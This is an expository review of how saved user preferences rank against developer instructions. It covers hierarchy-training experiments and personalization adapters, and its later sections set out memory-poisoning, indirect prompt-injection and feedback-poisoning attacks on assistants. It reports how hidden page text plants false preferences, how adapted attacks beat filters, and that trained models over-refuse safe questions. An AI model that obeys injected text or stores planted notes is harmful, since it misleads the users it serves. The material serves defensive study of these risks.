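Users of many assistants can write custom instructions, which software adds to every conversation, and the assistant may also keep memories. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats both as product features, whereas the Model Spec describes the model. The Spec's general rules still imply a rank for a saved preference, which depends on where the software puts the text.

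| Where the software puts "Ruth prefers casual Spanish" | Authority under the general rules | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| In a user message | User | The shop's instruction wins |
| In the output of a tool that searches her memories | None, unless a higher-level instruction grants it some | The shop's instruction wins |
| In a developer message after the shop's own | Developer | Read literally, Ruth's preference wins |

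The last case is plausible because Kirk and colleagues put their participants' profiles in the system message, where developers usually write their own rules. The Model Spec tells models to consider the intent behind instructions, so a model that follows this guidance might infer that the shop did not mean to give customers its own authority. The shop can avoid relying on that inference by adding a line saying that the profile contains customer preferences, which apply only where they don't contradict the shop's rules.

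Saved preferences can also conflict with the defaults that OpenAI sets. OpenAI has committed to never letting personalization in its own products, such as ChatGPT, override a principle above the guideline level. Tone and style are guidelines. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher, and OpenAI wants them to change only when the user explicitly asks. The model may therefore give shorter answers to a user who has often chosen short replies, but it shouldn't agree with a user's mistakes because that user has often chosen flattering ones. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require other developers to adopt the same rule.

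### How well models keep to the ranking

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet the Model Spec. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) cites two early tests of instruction hierarchies, both from 2025, that found serious weaknesses. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues showed that a claim of authority, such as professed expertise, could override the hierarchy in deployed models. In IHEval, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

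More recent models probably do better. In March 2026, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement across successive models, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer rules. The results are grouped by section of the Model Spec, so they don't show how often a model handles a case like Ruth's correctly.

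Bolliger and Jäger tested these conflicts directly, because their hierarchy has a separate level for a user's saved settings. The levels, from highest to lowest, are the platform's rules (level 0), the developer's system prompt (level 1), per-user configuration (level 2), the user's current message (level 3), and data or tool outputs (level 4). Any two levels can conflict, so there are ten possible pairings.

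In this order, saved settings outrank the user's current message. That makes sense for some of these settings, such as a content filter or an access tier, which a user shouldn't be able to switch off by asking. It makes less sense for language, format and length. If Ruth's setting is Spanish but she asks for one answer in English, the model must still answer in Spanish. Under OpenAI's hierarchy, the setting and the request have the same user authority if both arrive in user messages, so the model should follow her later request.

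### Building the conflicts

Bolliger and Jäger started with questions and answers from two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They used language models to write developer prompts for 15 subject areas and used templates to produce user settings in seven categories: language, formality, format, length, content filter, access tier and expertise.

To create a conflict, they set the relevant attribute in the user's settings to contradict the developer's prompt. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the dataset's answer twice, once to satisfy the developer and once to satisfy the user's settings. In the shop example, the training data would contain one answer in formal English, marked as preferred, and the same answer in casual Spanish, marked as rejected. Because the content is the same, the main difference for the model to learn is whose instruction the answer follows.

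They planned 500 such pairs among 7,000 conflicts of all ten kinds, plus 1,000 examples with three or more levels in conflict at once. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to refuse anything that looks like one, so they added 2,000 harmless requests containing suspicious words, such as "Forget about the history and just explain what Python is." For these requests, the preferred reply was an ordinary answer and the rejected one was a refusal. The final training set included about 8,700 of these 10,000 examples.

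The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Special tokens marked the beginning and end of each level's text, and a learned vector added to every token indicated its level. Ordinary fine-tuning first taught the model to read this format. Preference training followed in three stages. It began with conflicts between distant levels and added conflicts between adjacent levels, such as developer and user settings, in the last stage.

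### A loss that depends on rank

Ordinary DPO treats every conflict as equally serious. Gravity-weighted DPO subtracts an offset δ inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ)

As in DPO, Δ measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one. Here the preferred reply follows the higher level and the rejected reply follows the lower level. The version that worked best sets

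δ = α (j − i)(4 − i)

where *i* is the number of the level that should win, *j* is the number of the level that should lose, and α is 0.3. The first bracket is the distance between the two levels, and the second is the number of levels below the winner. For the shop's instruction against Ruth's setting, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 3 = 0.9. For a platform rule against an instruction hidden in a tool's output, it is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. A simpler, linear version leaves out the second bracket, so δ for the shop is only 0.3.

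Differentiating the loss shows what the offset does. The strength of the push to increase Δ is

β σ(δ − βΔ)

At the start of training, Δ is zero, so σ is 0.5 without an offset and 0.71 with an offset of 0.9. The offset makes the initial push about 42 percent stronger and also makes it last longer. With β = 0.1, the push falls to half its maximum only when Δ reaches 9, by which time training has multiplied the odds of formal English over casual Spanish by about 8,100. With the linear version, the push falls to that level when the odds have risen 20-fold.

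### Results for saved settings

The table shows the percentage of tests in which the model followed the higher-level instruction and not the lower-level one, as judged by GPT-4o. "Marked" prompts have the special tokens, and "plain" prompts present the same kind of conflict in ordinary text. The last column shows the percentage of matched harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Developer over saved settings, marked | Developer over saved settings, plain | Saved settings over current message, marked | All ten conflicts, marked | Harmless prompts refused |
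|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 63.3 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62.2 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 81.4 | 12.0 |
| Gravity-weighted, linear | 48.9 | 76.7 | 66.0 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| Gravity-weighted, full | 77.8 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 83.8 | 5.7 |
| Three levels only, linear | 51.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 77.8 | 7.4 |

On conflicts marked with special tokens, the model followed the developer's instruction over the user's settings 20 percent of the time before training and 77.8 percent after training with the full method. This increase greatly overstates what the model learned about whose instruction takes priority, because the untrained model had never seen the tokens and returned an empty reply to about half of all the marked conflicts. In plain text, it already put the developer first 63.3 percent of the time, and the full method raised that only to 70 percent, or two more correct answers in about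 30 tests.

The comparison with ordinary DPO is fairer, since both models had learned the format. The percentages for marked prompts are consistent with 45 tests, so the full method's lead is seven answers. Bolliger and Jäger trained each version only once, so a second run might give a different gap.

The last row of the table shows a version in which the researchers merged the platform's rules, the developer's prompt and the user's settings into a single top level. The model did well on most other conflicts but put the developer ahead of the user's settings only about half the time. It couldn't learn this ranking because the researchers had to leave such conflicts out of its training. Anyone who puts a user's profile in the same system message as the shop's rules therefore needs some other way to indicate whose wishes the profile contains.

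The full method did worst when a user's saved settings conflicted with the current message. But if the setting is only a preference, some of these "errors" are what the user would want. The training also made the model less likely to fully answer safe questions, though this barely showed on the researchers' own harmless prompts. On XSTest, a public set of safe questions that sound dangerous (such as how to "kill" a Python process), the model fully answered 80.6 percent before training and 55.6 percent after training with the full method.

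Bolliger and Jäger warn that a developer could use the same training to put commercial interests ahead of users, for example by stopping an assistant from acknowledging a product's flaws. A model that follows the hierarchy more closely is better only if the instructions at the top are reasonable.

### A preference without a source

In all these tests, the user's preference is text whose beginning and end the model can identify. When level vectors are used, they also mark every token of that text with its rank. When Bolliger and Jäger removed these vectors from the linear version, its refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose from 2.4 percent to 57.6 percent.

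If Ruth's preference for casual Spanish is stored in an adapter, there are no tokens to mark as hers. The model can't distinguish the adapter's effect from that of its other weights, so it can't identify the preference as a user's wish that the shop may overrule. DIAL, which also works outside the prompt, has the same weakness.

The outcome then depends on how strongly the instruction and the adapter each affect the output, rather than on whose wishes have priority. Suppose the shop's instruction makes formal English 99 times as likely as casual Spanish, and the adapter multiplies the odds of casual Spanish by 20. If the effects multiply, Ruth gets casual Spanish 17 percent of the time. If the instruction made formal English only 9 times as likely, she would get casual Spanish 69 percent of the time, although the shop's authority would be the same. The assistant also couldn't reliably tell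 her that the shop doesn't allow Spanish, because her preference isn't in its prompt.

### Learned personalization against style instructions

*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this argument. Its system, PsPLUG, places three learned vectors before the prompt of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. One is the same for all users, one comes from a profile of the user, and one comes from the current request. Like the vectors in *PRISM-X*, they affect the reply without adding any text to the prompt.

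The researchers gave the model LaMP's writing tasks along with one of four instructions: to be warm and humorous, sharply critical, concise and formal, or reflective and elaborative. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for scholarly titles. These scores measure word overlap with the title the author wrote. PPlug is an earlier system that also uses learned vectors.

| Method | No instruction | Warm | Critical | Concise | Elaborative |
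|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.426 | 0.248 | 0.304 | 0.441 | 0.206 |
| Four retrieved records | 0.459 | 0.259 | 0.312 | 0.464 | 0.217 |
| Text profile | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.302 | 0.458 | 0.285 |
| PPlug | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.422 | 0.471 | 0.322 |
| PsPLUG | 0.463 | 0.476 | 0.441 | 0.465 | 0.346 |

Song and colleagues call the fall in scores "personalization collapse" and present PsPLUG's higher scores as a success. But the original authors wrote their titles without instructions such as a request for warm humour, so a title that follows one should resemble the original less. The unpersonalized model's score fell almost as much as retrieval's, even though that model had no personalization to lose.

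These figures may be bad for the shop. The instruction to be warm changed the titles a great deal with retrieved text, but with learned vectors the titles stayed as close to the author's usual wording as they were without the instruction. This is what one would expect if the vectors were overriding the instruction.

PsPLUG's training may encourage this. Each training pair includes a style instruction. The preferred reply is the user's own text, written without seeing the instruction, and the rejected reply is the unpersonalized model's attempt to follow it. Song and colleagues intend this contrast to isolate what is personal about the user's text, but it also rewards the model for departing from the requested style. For the shop, the preferred reply in each pair would have to be the one that follows the instruction.

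Other results from the same experiments favour PsPLUG. On tweets, the warm instruction lowered its score from 0.523 to 0.457, a drop similar to those of the other personalized methods. When a language model and human raters judged the tweets for style, PsPLUG scored highest for all four instructions. A model with learned personalization can therefore still follow an instruction, at least when one reply can satisfy both, as a warm tweet that sounds like its author does. No reply can satisfy both when one calls for formal English and the other for casual Spanish.

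PsPLUG's vectors are also not private adapters. Song and colleagues say they left One PEFT Per User out of the tests with style instructions because its adapters fit each user's past style so closely that the model no longer responded to conflicting instructions. This is the most direct support for the structural argument, but they give no figures.

PsPLUG lets the shop control the strength of a user's vector by multiplying it by a number α, much like scaling an adapter. The shop's software could set α to 0, so the model wouldn't need to recognize whose preference it was. Like detaching an adapter, this would also remove preferences the shop has no reason to forbid, such as Ruth's liking for short answers. The effect of α also varied with the instruction. Scores were most stable for concise writing, and fell sharply at high values of α when the model had to write elaborate titles.

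### Training an adapter to yield

The structural argument shows that a model can't look up the source of a preference stored in an adapter, but it might not need to. In the reward formula r(x,y), the question *x* can include the developer's instructions, so the reward for casual Spanish can be high when the developer has no rule about language and low when the shop requires English. An adapter trained on both cases could learn to follow the shop's rule without representing the preference as Ruth's.

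Context distillation could produce the training data. A developer could put Ruth's preference in the prompt of a model that follows the hierarchy, collect its replies under many kinds of developer instruction, and train the adapter to reproduce them without her preference in the prompt. Where that model answered in formal English, the adapter would learn to do so too. As with distillation generally, the training might not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of instruction, and the adapter might then apply her preference even when the developer's instruction conflicts with it.

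The evidence so far is indirect. Bolliger and Jäger used LoRA to train their model to put developer instructions first, so weight updates can teach this priority. But all users shared one adapter, and their settings were always in the prompt. Song and colleagues included explicit instructions when they trained their vectors, but rewarded similarity to the user's own text. Neither study tested an adapter for a single user that was trained to yield to developer instructions.

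Such an adapter might also disturb a hierarchy the base model has learned, just as harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals. A developer who attaches Ruth's adapter to a well-trained model would need to repeat the conflict tests with the adapter in place, including tests of conflicts unrelated to her preferences.

### What synthetic conflicts leave out

Bolliger and Jäger had GPT-4o write the test scenarios, each with a specified winner and loser. Two models then rated the scenarios on measures that included how clear the conflict was, and the researchers automatically kept only those that scored high on every measure. This makes the results easier to interpret, but real instructions are often vague. The shop may insist on formal English because its staff check the conversations and read no other language, or it may only want to avoid slang. If it only wants to avoid slang, formal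 Spanish would respect its intent and give Ruth part of what she wants. On a test with one correct answer, a model gets no credit for working out what the shop meant, or for asking.

The training data included conflicts over language, but Bolliger and Jäger describe their training and test material as English-only and non-English uses as outside the study's scope. The results therefore provide little evidence about the shop's customers who actually write in Spanish.

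The tests also do not cover long conversations, in which a developer's instructions can lose influence. Ruth's saved note might lose influence along with the shop's instruction, or lose less if the software repeats the note above every question. A private adapter would keep affecting every token. Ruth might then get formal English at first and more and more Spanish later, even though neither she nor the shop had changed anything. Testing this would require the same preference as both a note and an adapter, and a developer's rule that applies for dozens of turns.

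Finally, the scenarios assume that a saved setting is genuine. Rank determines how much weight a model should give Ruth's preferences, but the model can't use it to detect whether someone else planted one of them in her saved memory. The scenarios also don't include real customers, who may not know that the shop has given its assistant instructions.

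## Security tests of planted false preferences

In memory poisoning, an outsider gets an assistant to store a false note about its user. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to summarize an article on a recipe site, and text hidden in the page leads the assistant to record that she trusts this site above all others. When she asks for dinner ideas a week later, the assistant correctly follows its notes and recommends the site's recipes, though she never expressed that preference.

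Companies already try to do this. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a business or website, typically as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind share links and buttons that offered to summarize a page. All 31 were real businesses, and some ran food and recipe sites. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, but it reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

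### One conversation or every later one

Text hidden in a page can also influence a reply directly, because the page is in the prompt when the model answers. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the assistant saves nothing, the effect ends with the conversation.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, distinguish the two cases, temporary and saved, in a study of Google's Gemini assistants. In their demonstration of the temporary case, text in a calendar invitation led Gemini to recommend an investment the user had not asked about. For the saved case, they rely on an earlier demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. In that test, a user asked Gemini to summarize a document and then continued the conversation. Gemini saved several false facts from the document, including an age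 and a liking for ice cream, and later gave the false age when asked.

Google told Embrace The Red that it considered both the likelihood and the impact of the risk low. Nassi and colleagues rate the harm from saved disinformation as minor, the same as for spam confined to one conversation. But their scale covers financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, not how long an effect lasts, which is the main difference between the two. After they reported their findings, Google added defences, including more confirmation requests before sensitive actions and classifiers to detect injected instructions.

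### Written, retrieved and acted on

A planted note affects a later answer only if the assistant writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. The overall success rate is therefore

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately. They paired ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with false notes that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 of the 700 pairs, the notes were about the user's preferences, the user's beliefs or the assistant's manner. In the other 200, they were meant to change what an agent does, for example with files. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the user's memory or take part in later conversations.

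The table gives the results for the first group of notes, in percent. Some assistants select what to save, while others rely on a separate program, such as Mem0, to do this. The last two columns are for later questions related to the planted note.

| Model | Written by the assistant itself | Written by a separate program | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 94 | 42 |
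| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 90 | 83 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 95 | 85 |

GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false note, but multiplying its rates for the three stages gives an overall success rate of about 50 percent. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall rates of 41.0 to 73.9 percent for these notes and 3.0 to 66.0 percent for notes about an agent's actions.

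The models differed in how often they stored false preferences and how often they acted on them. The two GPT models stored almost everything but acted on false preferences least often. Claude stored the fewest false notes, including only 6.5 percent of those about actions, but when such a note was in its prompt and the task was related, it acted on the note 60 percent of the time.

Planted preferences had little effect on unrelated subjects. When the later question was unrelated to the planted note, the system retrieved the note 3 to 8 percent of the time, and the attack's overall success rate was at most 1 percent. A false note that Ruth prefers a certain recipe site would therefore affect answers about dinner but probably not answers about her taxes.

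The storage rates depend heavily on the wording of the attack, which the researchers refined by automated search. With a simpler attack from earlier work, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2 percent of the notes, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 79 percent. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer notes when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These results show that the weakness also exists in real products, but they don't estimate how often an attack would succeed in everyday use, because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory.

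### How memory software changes the risk

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, kept the model the same and varied the software around it. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both. The attacks covered four ways in which an agent may write to memory:

- It follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
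- It applies a standing rule to save whatever seems important.
- It summarizes a session that has grown too long.
- It turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

On average, 50.46 percent of the attempts put a false entry into memory, and 41.05 percent of those entries affected a later session, but the rates differed widely between the agents. They were 34.25 and 17.40 percent for OpenClaw, and 66.67 and 64.70 percent for HERMES. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES.

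Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to two design choices. HERMES saves information more freely, and it adds its stored memory to the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw uses its memory only when the agent decides to search it. When a system always inserts the user's profile, false preferences reach the model as reliably as real ones. If the profile is in the system message, the model may even give a planted preference the same priority as a developer's instruction.

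*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five memory designs with four models. The attacker could reach the agents only through emails and calendar invitations. The agents stored about 98 percent of the planted content, and the attack later changed their behaviour about 60 percent of the time. Two of the designs, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite content before saving it and sometimes lost the planted part.

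False notes can also multiply. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through series of up to 60 tasks after they read one poisoned item. The researchers distinguish persistence, in which the original note stays in memory, from propagation, in which the agent writes the false content into new entries. For example, if Ruth's assistant picks the planted site for a dinner party, it may record that she used the site's recipes. This new note is accurate but also supports the false preference. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees.

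*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) reports that even without an attacker, ordinary conversations can gradually distort an agent's stored information in ways that affect its later security decisions. Checking only for hostile text would miss this distortion.

### Defences and their cost

Existing filters for prompt injection look mainly for commands, but a false preference can be worded as a plain statement. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44 percent of the attacks with obvious warning signs but only 42.50 percent of those that resembled legitimate information. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a different model, it caught 85 percent of planted commands but only 6 percent of the same attacks worded as descriptions or polite requests.

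Another defense is to tell the assistant not to save anything from outside documents. In *Hidden in Memory*, a simple instruction hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6 percent of the false preferences. An automatically refined instruction cut this to 1.2 percent, and the models still saved what users directly asked them to. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the refined instruction, the rate rose from 1.2 to 15.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2 to 64.6 percent for Kimi-K2.6. Combining the simple instruction with markers around all outside text held GPT-5.5 to 2.6 percent even against an adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half of the false preferences.

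The defence that Torres and colleagues propose checks memories twice. A saving policy decides what enters the store, and a screen examines each retrieved memory before the agent sees it. The middle of the policy's three levels has a language model score a candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four properties, then computes

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The policy admits the memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for something the user said and 0 for something from an unknown source.

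With these scores, the risk test can never reject a preference. Even one from an unknown source has a risk of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is under the limit. A preference also passes the usefulness test, whatever its trust score, if the model predicts it will be very useful later. A developer who wants to block planted preferences would have to lower the limit or raise the type score for preferences.

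The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks the first for signs of tampering. Together with the retrieval screen, it reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12 percent for three of the models and to an average of 20 percent for the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. The tests did not include attackers who know about the defence, and adapted attacks succeeded much more often against the refined instruction in *Hidden in Memory*.

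The reported loss of usefulness is small. With one memory design, the agents' answers matched reference answers less closely, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test questions covered contacts, deadlines and meetings in a simulated working week, and tasks that depended on them, rather than preferences. Content that could change the agent's behaviour gets the checklist's lowest safety score, and a low safety score is enough for rejection. Taken literally, this would also exclude Ruth's vegetarianism, since the purpose of saving a preference is to change behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a personalized assistant could use the strictest level and still remember what its user wants.

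### Corrupting shared weights through ratings

An outsider can also change the replies Ruth gets without touching her data if the developer trains one model on everybody's feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and rate replies. The attacker gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and rates those replies highly. When the developer next trains on user ratings, the model becomes more likely to produce the statement for everyone.

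The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them supplied by the attacker. In one test, the model chose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5 percent of the time before training and up to 65 percent afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's score on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who ran only such tests would miss the attack.

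Adding more honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does little to oppose them. If so, the effect depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share, and a company with millions of honest users can't rely on their ratings to cancel out a few hundred bad ones.

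The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The false facts had no effect in training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 percent were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, they appeared in 16 percent of replies. The attack worked better on code, where 200 poisoned examples led the model to use an insecure setting in 60 percent of its solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a false fact. A planted preference for one brand of pasta over another seems closer to the code example, though the study did not test such preferences. With DPO instead of the main training method, the reported effects were much smaller, at 11 percent on multiple choice and 5 percent in open-ended replies.

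*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose developers decided that such ratings were too biased to train on directly. For instance, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common. The developers used predictions of users' ratings only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies. Although they weren't trying to stop attackers, this should also make it harder for one user's ratings to change the model.

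### Whether a private adapter is safer

A private adapter limits the harm to one person, as does a false note in Ruth's saved memory. An outsider can't rate replies for her without getting into her account. If the developer trains her adapter only on her own choices between replies, a hostile web page has no direct way to change it.

A web page also can't rewrite an adapter while the assistant is answering. But the page is still in the prompt, so it can still manipulate that conversation, whatever the adapter contains. The lasting risk depends on what the developer uses for the next update:

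| Source of the update | What a planted preference can do |
|---|---|
| Ruth's own messages and choices | It has no direct way in, unless she copies hostile text into a message |
| Whole conversations, including documents and the assistant's replies | The planted text becomes training material |
| Her stored notes or profile | Any false note that is already in memory carries over to the adapter |

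The last source is a particular problem for a hypernetwork that works from a profile. Such a hypernetwork has every weakness that text memory has at the writing stage, and Ruth can't read the weights it produces.

Storing preferences in weights might weaken a planted one if it is only one training example among hundreds. But a parametric memory designed to keep single remarks, such as DPPM, should keep a false remark equally well if the system wrongly attributes it to Ruth. The false preference could also affect more answers than it would in text memory, because an adapter is always active, while text memory seldom retrieved a planted note for an unrelated question.

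None of these studies compares the same false preference planted in a text memory and in a private adapter under equal conditions. The closest is *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which sent identical user messages to models with and without weight updates during the conversation. It found that the updates raised compliance with harmful requests by 13 percentage points on average. The user was the attacker and targeted the model's refusals, not its knowledge of anyone's preferences. The conversation also stayed in the prompt in both conditions, so the result shows the added risk of updating weights while using a prompt, not the risk of replacing the prompt with weight updates.

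A fair test would give both systems the same history with the same planted remark. It would then measure how often each system acted on the false preference, on related and unrelated questions, and how much work it took to remove it.

### Finding and removing a false preference

Ruth can find a false note by reading her saved memories, as Microsoft advises. But she has to think to look, and she could easily overlook a plausible note, such as one that she trusts a recipe site she has visited. Gemini shows a message when it saves a memory, and Embrace The Red recommends that assistants also ask the user to confirm each new one. Confirmation would stop many attacks, but people may approve requests without reading them if an assistant asks often.

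Recording where each note came from would help more. If a "preference" is marked as coming from a web page and not from Ruth, the system can leave it unsaved or give it less weight. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking sources because a false entry may look the same as a genuine one. Later processing has to preserve these source labels, since a summary that merges Ruth's remarks with text from a page can lose the distinction.

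To repair a text memory, the developer must delete the note and everything derived from it. This is harder than an ordinary deletion because later entries may repeat the false preference in other words. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack removes all of these entries, but also removes anything Ruth herself has said since. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* proposes auditing each change to the stored information after a task and reversing only the dangerous ones.

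Nobody can find a planted preference by reading an adapter, so the developer has to test for it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes methods that probe an adapter's responses and scan its weights to detect hidden behaviour learned from poisoned training data. The paper is about adapters that people download and share. A planted preference may be harder to recognize in a private adapter, because a private adapter is supposed to make the model favour particular things.

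The developer can detach a suspect adapter at once, but must find and remove the planted text from Ruth's history before training a clean replacement. If any of it remains, the next update may bring the false preference back.

Shared weights are the hardest to repair because no individual user's records contain the cause, and the developer has to trace a change in the model to a few hundred ratings among perhaps millions. Returning to an earlier model removes the effect but also undoes every improvement made since then. Until the developer does this or retrains without the bad ratings, the false preference affects all users, including those who have turned personalization off.

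## Evidence from users and deployed assistants

Most of the studies so far used simulated users or records of what people once wrote. In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported on 87 real users who judged which of two answers they would rather receive, using their own ChatGPT questions and notes about their lives.

### Answers with and without memories

Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account that produced an editable profile and a list of recent questions. They then added events from the past month, with a target of 30. For each question, software retrieved nine of these notes. One of three models, picked at random, wrote two answers, one with the notes in its prompt and one without. Participants saw the answers side by side, with no label showing which one used the notes, and chose the one they would prefer to receive or marked them as about the same. After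 excluding failed attention checks and other unusable responses, the researchers had 821 judgements.

The researchers also varied the instructions. The conservative version told the model to use the notes only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version where relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive version whenever possible. The table shows which answer participants preferred, in percent.

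| Condition | With memories | Without memories | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1 | 36.5 | 15.4 |

Under ordinary instructions, neither the answers with memories nor those without had a clear lead. Urging the model to personalize more made the answers with memories less popular. Memories helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro badly. No weighted average of the three models' figures gives the overall figures for ordinary instructions, so the breakdown is a better guide to the direction of each model's effect than to its size.

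Two published examples suggest when notes about a user help. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without notes, the model had to ask what "them" meant. With notes that mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy, it suggested one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred that answer. Another participant had a presentation due the next day and asked when to work on it. The notes described this person as most productive around noon, so the model scheduled the main session for 12 to 2, but the participant much preferred the answer without notes. Neither participant gave a reason, but the first question lacked information that the notes contained, while the second was already complete.

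A language model first compared each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the 15 pairs per person with the largest differences that the notes supported. This tended to exclude questions for which memory hardly mattered and answers with unsupported changes, so the percentages don't estimate how often memory helps or harms in everyday use.

People's choices were also inconsistent. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. Suppose that each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability *p*, independently each time, and ignore ties. Two choices then agree with probability

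p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8, so about one choice in five would be an error. If Ruth chose between two replies ten times, about two of her choices would train a system incorrectly.

### Judges that favour memory

The researchers also gave automatic judges the 291 pairs of answers for which participants had a strong preference. Participants chose the answer with memories in 45.0 percent of these pairs. GPT-5.2, which saw the question, the notes and both answers, chose it in 67.2 percent. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that scores each answer separately, scored it higher in 81.1 percent.

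When the researchers removed the notes from Skywork's input, that figure fell to 19.6 percent, although the answers hadn't changed. Skywork's verdicts depended largely on whether it could see the personal information an answer referred to. GPT-5.2's confidence was little help in spotting its mistakes. It averaged 76.6 out of 100 when the model was right and 73.8 when it was wrong.

A small statistical model, trained on other participants' choices, predicted the preferred answer 72.8 percent of the time. The strongest predictors that someone would prefer the answer with memories were more headings and greater length than the other answer, followed by relevant notes and well-founded assumptions about the user. The choices may therefore partly reflect layout and length rather than memory.

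The researchers describe 72.8 percent as close to the 73.9 percent agreement between people's first and second choices. By the formula above, that agreement rate implies that about 85 percent of strong choices match a settled preference, so a judge that knew those preferences could exceed that rate and reach about 85 percent.

This weakens some benchmarks more than others. In PrefEval, Claude only had to check whether a reply broke a stated preference, and a manual check of its verdicts found few mistakes. Predicting whether Ruth would like a reply is harder, and a judge that sees her profile may reward replies just for mentioning it. This could distort comparisons between prompts and weight updates. A model that reads her profile might write "since you're vegetarian" above a recipe, while a model with a private adapter might give the same recipe without comment. A judge could then score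 the prompted reply higher. The study used only text memories, so it can't show whether this happens.

### What people want from system prompts

Along with Ruth's profile, the prompt contains the company's instructions, which she usually can't see. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people what they thought of such instructions. The researchers collected 1,309 system prompts from companies and public repositories, sorted their contents into seven topics, such as safety and communication style, and showed participants examples.

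About 68 percent of participants definitely wanted to be able to see system prompts, and another 21 percent wanted to in some situations, even though 72.5 percent accepted that publishing the prompts could create security risks. Participants also worried that instructions about communication style would restrict users' control, which is relevant to a preference like Ruth's for short answers.

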